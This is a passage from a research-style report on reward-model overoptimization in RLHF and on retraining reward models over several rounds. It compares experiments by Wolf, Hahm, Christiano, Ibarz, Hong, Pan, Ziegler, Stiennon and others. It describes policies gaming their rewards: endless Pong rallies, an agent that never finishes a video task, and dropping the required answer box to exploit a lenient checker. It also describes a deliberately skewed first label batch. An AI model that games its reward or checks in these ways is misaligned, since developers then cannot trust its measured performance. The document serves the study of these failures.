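Standardizing can also hide inflated proxy scores, the most familiar symptom of overoptimization. Wolf and colleagues don't specify which answers supply the mean and standard deviation. If these come from the same answers that the measure compares, the proxy and gold means agree by construction, and a proxy that inflates every score equally looks perfect. If they come from a fixed reference set, the inflation counts towards the discrepancy. Wang and colleagues avoid this by standardizing all their reward models once, against the pooled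 answers of three SFT policies, then taking the plain difference between proxy and gold scores.

One of Wolf and colleagues' results shows that a low discrepancy doesn't guarantee the best policy. When the proxy learned only from the newest batch of pairs, the discrepancy stayed low in the fourth round, but the policies trained against that proxy scored below those from the main configuration.

### A labeller that never wavers

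The simulated labels are more consistent than human ones because the gold model always picks the answer it scores higher, however small the difference. Wolf and colleagues did not flip any labels to imitate human disagreement, although Coste and colleagues had done so.

The simulated labels probably inflate the results of the later rounds more than those of the first. Two answers from a policy that has already been through training are likely to be closer in quality than two from the SFT policy, and people are least reliable on close pairs. If one answer leads by 0.1 on the Bradley–Terry scale, a person picks it about 52% of the time. The gold model picks it every time, so the proxy gets a clear signal from a pair on which human labels would be nearly random.

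The gold model is also a learned reward model, though much larger than the proxies, and it presumably has its own quirks. If it overrates long answers, for example, its labels train the proxy to overrate them too, the policy learns to write long answers, and the gold score rises. Retraining can't correct an error that the labeller shares with the measure of quality, and in this experiment the gold model is both. The recovery is therefore closer to an upper limit than to what a developer should expect with human labellers and users.

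Wang and colleagues give some indication of how much gold models vary. Their two gold models, from different model families, agreed with each other on 91.4% of a set of test pairs. Two judge models from a third family agreed with the combined gold score on about 86%. If two policies differ only slightly in gold score, a different gold model might well reverse their ranking.

### Larger models

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a direct repeat of the four-round experiment with larger models. Later papers mostly cite the result, and they emphasize different parts of it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes retraining as slowing overoptimization with diminishing gains, while *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the result as evidence that the failures persist.

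The decline that retraining is supposed to repair does occur in bigger models. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies judges that write out their verdicts. In one experiment, the policy and the judge each had 4 billion parameters, about ten times as many as Wolf and colleagues' policy. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's Elo rating (the scale used in chess) from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from a separate gold judge fell from 803 to 502.

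Several experiments from 2026 update the reward model during training but omit something a replication would need. In their language model experiment, Gauthier and colleagues retrained only the reward model's final layer, on top of a frozen network. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) retrains the reward model on the policy's latest answers without a labeller. The method estimates the average reward for each prompt, treats answers well above it as good and answers well below it as bad, and trains the reward model to separate the two groups further. A policy trained with the improved reward model won 54.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with a model as judge, up from 51.7%. On a harder benchmark, the figure rose from 30.2% to 33.9%. But because the method uses no outside judgement, an answer that the reward model badly overrates goes into the good group and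 may end up with an even higher score.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues took six policies that had trained for 600 steps, swapped in edited reward models, and trained for 200 more. Before each run, they forecast the edit's effect on the proxy–gold gap from the current policy's answers and the scores of both reward models. Over the first 30 steps, the forecast ranking of the edits matched the actual ranking with a rank correlation of 0.94. By step 200, the ranking of the deliberately altered reward models had reversed, while that of three real upgrades held. A correction that narrows the gap at the start of a round may therefore not narrow it most by the end.

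Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, came closest to Wolf and colleagues' main configuration. They ran five rounds, keeping all the old pairs and restarting from the initial policy each time, with a 7-billion-parameter policy and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the labeller. But they had trained the initial policy to answer prompts containing "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that did not, about half the time each. In the first batch of pairs, only the winner mentioned "AI" in 41% of cases, and only the loser did in 0.12%. The reward model learned to favour the word as well as the quality.

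In each of the first three rounds, the share of answers that mentioned "AI" climbed quickly towards 100%. It climbed more slowly in the fourth round, and retraining suppressed most of the increase only in the fifth. The fifth policy's win rate against the starting policy also rose more slowly than those of earlier policies.

The labeller was not at fault. When Hahm and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 pairs of similar answers that differed mainly in whether they used the word "AI", it chose the one without it 79% of the time. But by the end of the first round nearly every answer mentioned "AI", so in most of the new pairs both answers did, and labels on those pairs carried no information about the word. They could only dilute the misleading first batch. That batch held 5,120 pairs and each later round added 2,560, so it still made up half the data in the third round and a third in the fifth.

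## What to carry over from one round to the next

Each round after the first starts with labels, reward models and a partly trained policy from earlier rounds. Wolf and colleagues' main configuration kept all the labels, used only the newest reward model and restarted the policy each round. They also tested alternatives to each choice. Discarding labels lowered quality somewhat, and continuing from the last policy lowered it a great deal. Different ways of combining reward models gave similar results, at least with the smaller proxy.

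### Old labels

In the fourth round, a new reward model can learn from the newest 1,000 pairs, from 1,000 sampled equally from every round, or from all 4,000. Wolf and colleagues tried all three, restarting the policy from the SFT policy each time.

All three variants prevented the collapse past 200 nats that ruined the first policy. Keeping everything gave the highest gold scores, with most of its lead between 50 and 200 nats. The mixed sample came second, slightly ahead of the newest pairs alone, and this ranking had appeared by the second round. The small difference between those two is uncertain because the newest-only variant ran with four random seeds instead of eight.

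The newest-only runs are the closest thing in the experiment to a matched-label comparison. Their fourth reward model learned from exactly as many pairs as the first one did, yet its policy held up at distances where the first policy collapsed. A larger training set can't explain that, so some of the benefit of retraining must come from where the answers came from. (The earlier labels still played an indirect part, since they shaped the policies that wrote the later answers.)

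The extra lead from keeping every round's comparisons looks more like an effect of the amount of data, since the mixed sample also covers every round but the full set is four times larger by the end. The additional training steps probably don't matter, since repeated passes over the same comparisons didn't help in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

A mixture of old and new pairs does at least as well as the same number of new ones, probably because each policy's training restarts from the SFT policy. The policy produces many kinds of answers during training, and the newest pairs cover only the kinds the previous policy produced late in its training.

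Wolf and colleagues also checked whether missing prompts made the mixed sample worse. Their algorithm uses the same prompts in every round, so a random draw can pick one prompt several times and skip another. With 250 independent draws from each of four rounds, the sample would miss about 32% of the prompts. A version that included each prompt exactly once did slightly better between 100 and 250 nats.

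The toy simulation by Gauthier and colleagues also supports keeping old data, since only the full history reliably prevented collapse. A store of 500 samples covered only the most recent 100 of the 4,000 iterations, while the full history grew to 20,000 samples. However, they kept training the same reward model, whereas Wolf and colleagues started a new one each round. The problem has also arisen in a deployed system, Llama 2, where Meta's team went back to older samples after one version lost some of its skill at rhyming.

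Keeping everything is a poor policy when the early labels mislead, as the skewed first batch did in Hahm and colleagues' experiment.

### Old reward models

Instead of pooling the labels, a developer can pool the reward models trained on them. Wolf and colleagues compared the newest model alone with three combinations:

- the mean of all the models' scores
- the minimum of all the scores, which they call worst-case optimisation
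- a single model whose weights are the average of all the models' weights

Taking the minimum of the reward models' scores can remove an old overestimate that taking the mean would only reduce. Suppose the first reward model gives some odd type of answer 5 points and the three later ones, trained on such answers, give it 1. The mean is 2, so a quarter of the original error remains. The minimum is 1, which removes the error entirely. But the minimum also gives a low score to a good new kind of answer if any old model underrates it.

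The minimum is also weak because each reward model's zero point is arbitrary, and Wolf and colleagues' formula takes the minimum of the raw scores. If one model's scores are all two points lower than the others', that model will determine the minimum almost every time and the others will hardly matter. The mean avoids this problem because a constant shift in one model changes every answer's mean by the same amount.

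With proxies of 70 million parameters, the choice made little difference. Every version beat the first round and reached similar gold scores up to a distance of about 50 nats. Taking the mean did not significantly improve on the newest model alone, which agrees with what Coste and colleagues found for a single round. Averaging the weights made a visible difference only at intermediate distances. None of the combinations matched a single reward model trained on all the labels.

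At 160 million parameters, the mean and the minimum improved more than any other option, and by the fourth round they nearly matched keeping all the labels. Wolf and colleagues take this to mean that combining models helps once the models are expressive enough.

It isn't obvious why proxy size matters so much here. The combined models had learned from quite different data. If each saw only its own round's 1,000 pairs, together they had as much information as the pooled set, split into four small parts. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models needed about as many comparisons as smaller ones to beat chance, but they add that other internal results at OpenAI contradicted this. If those other results are right, a larger proxy would learn more from 1,000 pairs and splitting the labels would do less damage, but two proxy sizes are too few to tell.

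### Where the policy starts

The third choice is the policy's starting point. It can restart from the SFT policy, continue from the last policy, or start somewhere between. For the last option Wolf and colleagues used linear interpolation towards initialisation (LITI), which mixes the weights of the policy at the start and end of the previous round:

start of round k = (1 − η) × (start of round k − 1) + η × (end of round k − 1)

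With η = 1, each round starts from the last policy, and with η = 0, each round restarts from the SFT policy. With η = 0.5, the third round would start from a blend of one quarter SFT policy, one quarter first trained policy and one half second trained policy.

Restarting from the SFT policy each round worked best, and no other starting point gave a better gold score at any given KL distance. Continuing with the previous round's policy did worst of all the variants. That policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, and its mean gold score stayed at or below zero through the third and fourth. The sign of the score is weak evidence by itself, but runs that restarted from the SFT policy and used the same kind of mixed label sample improved with each round.

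LITI's results were in between. It improved steadily on average, and more so with the larger proxy, but it couldn't recover the individual seeds that had overoptimized badly. Wolf and colleagues suspect that it would match restarting with more rounds, but they didn't test this.

One reason an overoptimized policy is hard to bring back is its falling entropy, meaning that its answers become less varied. Suppose the policy writes a bad type of answer with probability p and a good type otherwise, and a corrected reward model scores the good type Δ points higher. In the simplest form of policy gradient, the push towards the good type is

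p (1 − p) Δ

At p = 0.5 that is 0.25Δ. At p = 0.999 it is about 0.001Δ, or 250 times smaller, even though the reward model is now right, because PPO learns only from answers the policy writes and this policy almost never writes a good one.

Labelling has the same problem. Of 1,000 new pairs from that policy, about two would set a good answer against a bad one. The number could be even lower, because Wolf and colleagues drew the answers for labelling with nucleus sampling at 0.9, which discards the least likely words at each step. If every good answer has to begin with a word that the policy now picks 0.1% of the time, no new pair will contain a good answer. The reward model can still learn what good answers look like from the older pairs in the mixed sample, but those pairs don't make the policy's own answers more varied.

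KL distance from the SFT policy also accumulates over rounds. When a round starts from a trained policy, the KL penalty measures distance from that policy, so it penalizes a move back towards the SFT policy as much as a move further away. In these runs the penalty was too weak to matter, since at a weight of 0.0001 a shift of 200 nats lowers the reward by 0.02 points.

### A continuing policy that kept improving

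Continuing from the previous policy can work under other conditions. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) trained policies of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters in two or three stages. Each stage started from the previous stage's policy and measured the KL penalty from it. They collected no new labels. All 278,496 pairs came from the SFT policy, and an 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled them.

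Before each stage they retrained the reward model on the same pairs with new weights. If the current policy would write a pair more often than the SFT policy did, the pair counts for more:

w = [ π(winner) π(loser) ] / [ π₀(winner) π₀(loser) ]

Weighting each old pair by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the SFT policy makes the loss on old pairs equal, on average, to the loss on fresh pairs from the current policy. The labeller's behaviour cancels out because it is the same in both cases. But the guarantee loosens in proportion to the largest weight, and for whole answers these ratios can be extremely large or small.

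To control this, Ackermann and colleagues raise the weights to the power 0.001, which removes nearly all of the correction. A pair that the current policy is e¹⁰⁰ times less likely to write than the policy that wrote it still counts about 90% as much as it would without the correction.

Their results give the share of answers that the gold model preferred to a reference answer:

| Task and policy | One reward model | Two stages | Three stages |
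|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The win rate rose from the second stage to the third in five of the six rows, mostly by one or two points. Only the first row averages several seeds, and its standard deviations are between 1.7 and 2.9 points, so most of the third-stage gains are within the noise.

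Much of the improvement didn't need a new reward model. In a separate run with the 1-billion-parameter policy, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the KL penalty's reference point while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. About two thirds of the three-stage gain therefore came from letting the policy move further while the original reward model was still useful. Lowering the penalty weight in ordinary PPO also helped, but less than the full method did.

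The two experiments differ in so many ways that no single cause explains why one continuing policy did well and the other collapsed. Ackermann and colleagues trained their reward model on hundreds of times more labels and used a penalty weight of 0.05, compared with 0.0001 in the other experiment, though the reward scales differed. Their policies had probably not overoptimized by the end of each stage, so the next stage had nothing to undo.

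### Does this refute the multi-round formula?

Gao and colleagues' formula, in which k rounds gain βd log k over a single round, describes a policy that continues training from one round to the next. That variant did worst in Wolf and colleagues' experiment.

The formula does not say that any continuing policy will improve, however. It divides a fixed distance into shorter and shorter rounds. Wolf and colleagues kept the rounds long and added more of them, and each ran for the full 6,000 steps, enough to carry the first policy past 200 nats. Here is what the formula gives for four consecutive rounds of 200 nats each, with the same invented values as before (α = 1, β = 0.4):

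| Round | Gold score at the start | Peak during the round | Gold score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.79 | −0.84 |
| 2 | −0.84 | 0.95 | −1.69 |
| 3 | −1.69 | 0.10 | −2.53 |
| 4 | −2.53 | −0.74 | −3.38 |

Each round goes past its break-even point, so it ends lower than it started. If every round stopped at its peak, about 20 nats in, the four together would reach 7.2. The values are made up, and the resemblance to the real runs shouldn't be taken too seriously, but the formula can produce a continuing policy that gets worse with every long round.

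The assumptions are less reliable than the formula. The table holds α and β constant, so every round begins with a rise of 1.79. If falling entropy leaves a policy with little room to improve, as Wolf and colleagues believe, α shrinks from round to round, and the later peaks would be lower than the table shows.

The other assumption, that distances add, remains untested. Wolf and colleagues' later rounds started much further from the SFT policy, but that would happen under almost any rule. Measuring each round's distance from both its own start and the SFT policy would settle it. Two rounds of 200 nats should end 800 nats from the SFT policy if the distances add, and closer if the second round changes direction.

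In the restarting runs, each policy moves the whole distance from its starting point against a single reward model, and later policies do better because the reward model is better. In Gao and colleagues' formula, this improvement corresponds to a smaller β, and the log k term contributes nothing.

### What each choice costs

None of these choices changes the labelling bill of 4,000 pairs. Discarding old pairs only wastes labels that someone has already paid for.

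The computing costs do differ. The figures below assume that the combined reward models each learn from their own round's pairs:

| Choice | Pairs used in reward model training, all rounds | Reward models that score each answer in round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Newest pairs, or a mixed sample | 4,000 | 1 |
| All pairs | 10,000 | 1 |
| Mean or minimum of all models | 4,000 | 4 |
| Averaged weights | 4,000 | 1 |

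Keeping all the data means 2.5 times as much reward model training over four rounds, and the ratio grows with the number of rounds. The extra training still took little compute in this experiment. With five passes over the data and batches of 32, it comes to about 1,560 training steps instead of 625 for a reward model of 70 million parameters, compared with 24,000 PPO steps on a policy nearly six times its size. Running four reward models side by side is more demanding, because it adds time and memory to every PPO step.

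Wolf and colleagues report 35 hours of computing per seed and configuration, but don't give separate figures for restarting the policy and continuing to train it. Restarting saves no time, since each round repeats the policy training from the beginning. Continuing could save time if later rounds were shorter, but in their runs every round was the same length.

Ackermann and colleagues kept the total number of training samples fixed. Their three-stage runs used 300,000 samples for summaries, the same as ordinary PPO, and the only extra work was retraining the reward model. But retraining it after every 25,000 or 50,000 samples gave worse results than after every 100,000. They attribute this to the value network, which PPO uses to estimate how good an answer is likely to be. It starts afresh whenever the reward model changes and gives poor estimates at first, so a short round may end before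 PPO has begun to learn anything useful.

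## Games, simulated robots and mathematics, where the true score is known

Wolf and colleagues measured quality with a learned gold model, but some tasks have an exact score, such as the points in a video game, the distance a simulated robot has walked, or whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Researchers can hide that score from the policy, train it on a learned reward, and then measure directly how far the learned reward has diverged from the true score.

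### Labels at the start or throughout training

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained policies on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games without access to the true score. A labeller watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair. The researchers fitted the reward model to these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, summing its predicted rewards over each clip, and trained the policy on the latest version of it. In many runs the labeller was a program that always picked the clip with the higher true score. With 700 of its labels, the simulated robots did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward.

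The team normally collected labels throughout training, at a decreasing rate. For the simulated robots, a quarter of the labels covered clips from an untrained policy, and the rest covered clips from the current policy. To test whether the timing mattered, the team also ran a version that collected all the labels at the start.

The two versions used nearly the same number of labels, so label count can explain little of the difference. Both used 700 labels for the robots, with five runs each. On Atari, with three runs each, the version with early labels used 5,000 and the normal version 5,500.

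The version with early labels performed poorly. Christiano and colleagues published learning curves without a table of scores, so it is hard to say how much worse it did on each task. In their Pong example, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same shots. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward. That makes sense if the early clips came from an untrained player, because they would rarely show a point being won.

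The experiment probably overstates how much fresh labels would help with language models. Its policies began as random networks, and almost none of their early behavior resembled good play. An SFT policy already writes passable answers, so a reward model can learn much more from labels on the policy's first answers.

On Atari, the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 labels so that new ones would have enough influence. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by keeping all their comparison pairs, but they never had more than 4,000.

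### Frozen reward models in nine Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, froze the reward model at the end of training instead of the beginning. They used nine Atari games and first trained each policy to imitate an expert player. The main training ran for 500 rounds of 100,000 steps. After each round, the program labelled new clips and the reward model trained further on all the labels so far. The full schedule had 6,800 labels, 500 of them from before the main training. The number of new labels fell from about 50 per round to about 5 by the end.

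They then took the reward model from the most successful run in each game, froze it and trained a new policy against it from scratch. The frozen model had already learned from the full set of labels, including those on clips of skilled play, whereas the reward model in the original run had started with a few hundred. Despite this advantage, the new policy did not score significantly higher in any of the nine games than the policies that had trained alongside their reward models. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it scored much lower, and the predicted reward rose sharply during training while the true score plummeted.

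Ibarz and colleagues added those three games to the usual set because they are hard to explore. They also attribute the failures partly to timing. The learned reward generally tracked the true one well over 1,000 steps but less closely over 25, and a policy could exploit rewards that came at slightly the wrong moment.

When the reward model kept learning, exploits appeared but did not last. The true score sometimes dipped while the predicted reward rose, especially with noisy labels, and then recovered. Once the policy uses an exploit often, it also appears in the clips sent for labelling, and the labeller can mark it down. A policy that has found an exploit tends to repeat it, which may be why so few labels per round were enough late in training.

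The frozen runs resemble one round of Wolf and colleagues' main configuration, which also restarts the policy against a fixed reward model. A new policy can reach situations that the old one never did, for which the reward model has no labels. Restarting still worked well with language models, perhaps because every policy started from the same SFT policy. But the last policy in any such schedule trains against a reward model that nobody will correct afterwards.

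After 500 rounds of retraining, the learned reward was still less useful than the true score. The same algorithm trained on the true score did better in seven of the nine games, with 106,000 points against 35,000 in Hero and 12,400 against 500 in Seaquest. The comparison favours the true score because the labels covered less than 1% of the policy's experience. Preference pairs also cause part of the shortfall, because a 10-point clip gets the same label whether it loses to a clip worth 11 points or one worth 100.

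### Updating the reward model at every step

In mathematics, a program can compare a model's final answer with a reference answer and use the result as the reward. A learned reward model can still help, because such programs can reject a correct answer over its format. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested one such program, Math-Verify, on 1,098 labelled solutions. Of the solutions it accepted, 96% were correct, but it accepted only 63% of the correct ones.

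They therefore trained VerifyRM, a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters that takes the problem, the reference answer and a solution, and estimates the probability that the solution is correct. Its training data were 58,738 solutions on which Math-Verify and a language model judge agreed. On a separate test it was right 89.42% of the time, compared with 79.93% for Math-Verify.

Cooper, their training method, updates both models at every step:

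1. The policy writes 16 solutions to each problem and VerifyRM scores them. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO, then makes solutions more likely if they scored above the average for their problem, and less likely if they scored below it.
2. For each problem, the method picks at random one solution that Math-Verify accepts. A second language model rewrites it to reach a wrong answer, and Math-Verify checks that the new answer is wrong. VerifyRM then trains on the pair.

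With r for VerifyRM's score before its conversion to a probability, and σ for the function that turns a score difference into a Bradley–Terry probability, the loss in the second step is

−log σ( r(accepted solution) − r(rewritten solution) )

No person labels anything, and only the accepted solution in each training pair is a fresh policy sample. VerifyRM never trains on the policy's own wrong solutions, even those it scores highly. This is a strange omission in a method meant to stop a policy from exploiting its reward model. A plausible reason is that 28% of the solutions rejected in the test of Math-Verify were correct, so training on rejected solutions as bad examples would teach VerifyRM to mark down correct answers in unusual formats.

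Hong and colleagues trained two small models on 10,000 problems, going through the set ten times. They compared Cooper with two baselines, one that used Math-Verify as the reward and one that used VerifyRM without updating it. MATH500 is a standard set of 500 test problems, and the averages cover five mathematics tests:

| Reward | Qwen 1.5B, MATH500 | Qwen 1.5B, average | Llama 1B, MATH500 | Llama 1B, average |
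|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.63% | 54.57% | 29.58% | 38.50% |
| Math-Verify | 57.55% | 57.48% | 34.20% | 42.19% |
| Static VerifyRM | 29.70% | 29.17% | 20.70% | 24.80% |
| Updated VerifyRM (Cooper) | 58.05% | 58.02% | 34.88% | 42.69% |

(The paper prints 54.93% and 38.91% as the Qwen averages for the starting model and the static run, but the individual scores give the lower figures above.)

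With the static VerifyRM, the Qwen policy's MATH500 score fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, as its training reward jumped to nearly 1.0. Its final score in the results table was 29.70%. With Cooper, the training reward stayed near 0.5 and the policy finished at 58.05%.

VerifyRM's output is a probability, so it can be compared directly with the share of correct answers. The static version ended up rating almost every training solution as correct, while the policy solved fewer than a third of the test problems. The gap is therefore roughly 0.7, though the training and test problems are different.

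The updated VerifyRM's accuracy on its own test stayed around 89.7% throughout, almost the same as the static version's 89.42%. A developer could not have predicted from that accuracy alone that one policy would finish 28 points ahead of the other.

### How large the gain is

The 28-point difference at the end of training is a poor measure of what updating adds, because stopping the static run at its peak of about 58% would have given almost the same result as Cooper.

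A developer with an answer checker can also do without a learned reward model. Training on Math-Verify alone reached 57.55%, and Cooper improved on Math-Verify alone by only 0.50 points on MATH500, equivalent to two and a half problems, and 0.54 points on the five-test average.

The results table doesn't show the spread across repeated runs, and gains of this size are hard to tell from noise. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, used 60 random seeds to establish that choosing training problems more carefully gained the same Qwen model 0.8 points. Doubling the initial learning rate came within half a point of that.

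Cooper beat Math-Verify in eight of the ten combinations of model and test, which is some evidence of a real effect. But when Hong and colleagues rounded VerifyRM's scores to 0 or 1, the only scores Math-Verify gives, the Qwen policy's MATH500 score dropped to 57.15%, below the Math-Verify baseline.

The comparison with the static reward model also doesn't control for the number of labels. Over ten passes through the problems, the updated VerifyRM could train on up to 100,000 new pairs, in addition to its original 58,738 examples. These extra labels took only computing time to produce, but continuous updating with human preference labels would also require people to do the labeling.

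### Verifiers that learn without an answer key

*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) describes a method that updates a critic a few times after each policy update. The critic is a network that predicts from an unfinished answer whether the final one will be correct, and it trains on fresh answers scored by a checker.

*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a trained verifier with an untrained one. The method uses no answer key during training. The policy writes 32 solutions to a problem, and the most common final answer serves as the label. Training on these majority answers can go badly wrong because it makes the policy more consistent, including in its mistakes. In a run that relied on majority votes alone, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80%.

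Pan and colleagues therefore have the same model verify the solutions that reached the majority answer, and they drop the problem unless most verdicts are favourable. During policy training, the verifier also learns to accept majority answers and reject the rarest ones. The share of wrong solutions it caught rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, while it still discarded only about 5% of correct ones.

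Training the verifier accounted for most of the gain. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the first-attempt score on MATH500 was 69.0% with a trained verifier, 64.6% with an untrained one and 65.1% with majority votes alone. Averaged over four tests, the scores were 36.9%, 33.4% and 33.1%. However, the policy and verifier share weights, so the untrained verifier still changed as the policy learned to solve problems, and training the model to verify may have improved its problem-solving directly.

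A verifier may also help little on many problems. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, found that verification improved label accuracy most, by more than 5%, on problems where the model's answers disagreed widely. Where the answers agreed moderately or strongly, the improvement was close to zero.

Updating the verifier can itself cause a collapse. When Pan and colleagues combined majority votes with an existing training method that did not balance accepted and rejected examples, the verifier learned to reject everything, and the policy's accuracy after revising its answers dropped from about 45% to nearly zero. Their own method, which trains on equal numbers of accepted and rejected examples, stayed stable, though it also replaced PPO with GRPO.

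### Rewards that fail even when fresh

Singh and colleagues also tested a reward that cannot become outdated as the policy changes, because the method recomputes it at every update. They cut each solution at several points, sampled continuations from the current policy, and had a checker mark every continuation to find the share that reached the right answer. A step earned credit if it raised that share.

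Adding this reward with a small weight made no difference larger than 3 points. With a large weight, the policy finished 12.4 points behind ordinary GRPO, and its accuracy fell from 25% to 12% during training. The step-level part of the reward still pushed in almost exactly the same direction as an independent estimate, so a wrong direction doesn't explain the loss. The KL distance from the starting policy was about 30 times that of the runs with a small weight, which Singh and colleagues consider consistent with over-optimizing the reward. Fresh samples alone may not prevent this problem when a policy is optimized too strongly for one signal.

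Where developers can measure the final outcome, they can also phase out the learned reward. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a policy that edits video with software tools and earns extra reward for good intermediate steps. When the weight on this step reward stayed fixed, the step reward kept rising after update 30 while the reward for the result fell. The policy kept gathering evidence without finishing, and 44.1% of its attempts were truncated, compared with 0.3% when it trained on results alone. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 brought the average on three types of task to 0.568, compared with 0.559 for training on results alone. On a fourth type, it raised the gain over the untrained model from 0.050 to 0.141.

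In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the success rate peaked and then declined while the learned reward kept rising. Training several reward models on different parts of the data and using them together did not help, because all their scores kept rising too.

### Where the exact score stops helping

Even an answer checker can reward the wrong thing. The default checker in Singh and colleagues' experiments accepted the last number in a solution if the policy hadn't put its answer in the required box, and policies gradually stopped using the box. A stricter checker prevented this without lowering accuracy. The researchers could easily find and fix the loophole because they could read the checker's rules, which isn't possible with a neural reward model.

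In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, human labels gave clearly worse results than program-generated labels in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Montezuma's Revenge the labeller penalized deaths, which the game does not, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout the labeller cared more about hitting the ball than scoring, so the policy sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. More rounds of labels with the same preferences would only reinforce these behaviours.

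Open-ended writing has no score that would expose such a habit. It also lacks a consistent check like comparing a final number with a reference, which stays equally easy however good the policy becomes.

Comparing final answers isn't enough to score a mathematical proof, because a proof can reach the right conclusion through faulty steps. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains its proof-writing policy against a learned verifier instead. When the policy had to write and assess a proof in a single response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. A policy's own verdicts are therefore a poor source of labels for retraining its verifier.

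## Retraining on comparisons made by people

Open-ended writing has no answer key, so people have to judge it. That is expensive, and few teams have tested retraining with human labels from start to finish. Most of the published evidence comes from three projects that ran between 2019 and 2022, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, with models of at most 52 billion parameters. OpenAI's first project and Anthropic's project each tried to hold the number of labels equal.

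### Equal numbers of labels, collected two ways

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on four tasks. Two were about style: continuing a passage of fiction in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive way. The other two were summarizing Reddit posts and news articles. Labellers saw four answers at a time and picked the best, so the reward model learned from a four-way version of the Bradley–Terry formula:

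P(a person picks answer b) = exp(r(b)) / [ exp(r(1)) + exp(r(2)) + exp(r(3)) + exp(r(4)) ]

In the offline version of the experiment, every label concerned answers from the starting policy. In the online version, people kept labelling the current policy's answers while PPO ran. By the time PPO had used n of its 2 million samples, the team wanted this many labels:

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) (1 − (1 − n / 2,000,000)²)

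Here N₀ is the number of labels collected before PPO started and N is the final total. Under this schedule, three quarters of the later labels arrive in the first half of training. PPO paused whenever the labellers fell behind. The team retrained the reward model 19 times, each time starting afresh on all the labels collected so far.

For the style tasks, the timing of the labels made almost no difference. With 5,000 labels each, the online policy won 50% of comparisons with the offline one on cheerfulness and 52% on descriptiveness. Ziegler and colleagues kept these policies to a KL divergence of about 10 and 6 nats from the starting model, and 5,000 labels worked about as well as 20,000, so the first reward model probably had little left to learn.

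The summaries were different. This table shows how often labellers preferred the online policy with 60,000 labels to three others:

| Opponent | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, 60,000 labels | 64% | 65% |
| Online, 30,000 labels | 40% | 62% |
| Online, 15,000 labels | 79% | 47% |

(The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit where its results table has 64%.)

Each percentage comes from 1,024 articles with three labellers per article, so the sampling error is roughly 1.6 points. The labellers therefore preferred the online policy to that particular offline policy. But each row compares single training runs, and the lower rows show how much runs can differ. On Reddit posts, a policy with 60,000 labels lost 60% of the time to one with 30,000, when it should have done at least as well. If chance differences in training can move a result ten points in the wrong direction,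 they could also account for a good part of a 14-point lead, although a lead of that size on both datasets makes pure chance less likely.

Ziegler and colleagues give a similar warning about ROUGE, a score that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. On news articles the online policy averaged 28.7 and the offline one 25.6, a gap they say may be "largely noise". In a web post about the project, OpenAI says without qualification that the summarization tasks require online collection.

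### From a continuous stream to batches

The online system was hard to run. It interleaved labelling, reward model training and PPO, so a bug in any one stopped all three. By the time the labelling company identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have learned from that worker's labels. Ziegler and colleagues recommended the batched loop that most later work follows, in which the reward model stays frozen while the policy trains.

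Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, adopted it for Reddit summaries, with policies of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. Over the project they trained four generations of reward model, each on all the labels collected so far. Adding up their list of label sources gives this history:

| Generation | Labels in total | New labels | What most of the new pairs contained |
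|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,790 | 10,790 | Human-written summaries and answers from an SFT policy |
| 2 | 41,914 | 31,124 | The same, with a larger SFT policy |
| 3 | 47,145 | 5,231 | Best-of-n and PPO answers chosen or trained with earlier reward models |
| 4 | 64,709 | 17,564 | Answers from PPO policies trained against generation 3 |

About 12,000 of the labels in the last batch involved at least one answer from a PPO policy trained against the third generation. These labels make up less than a fifth of the final dataset.

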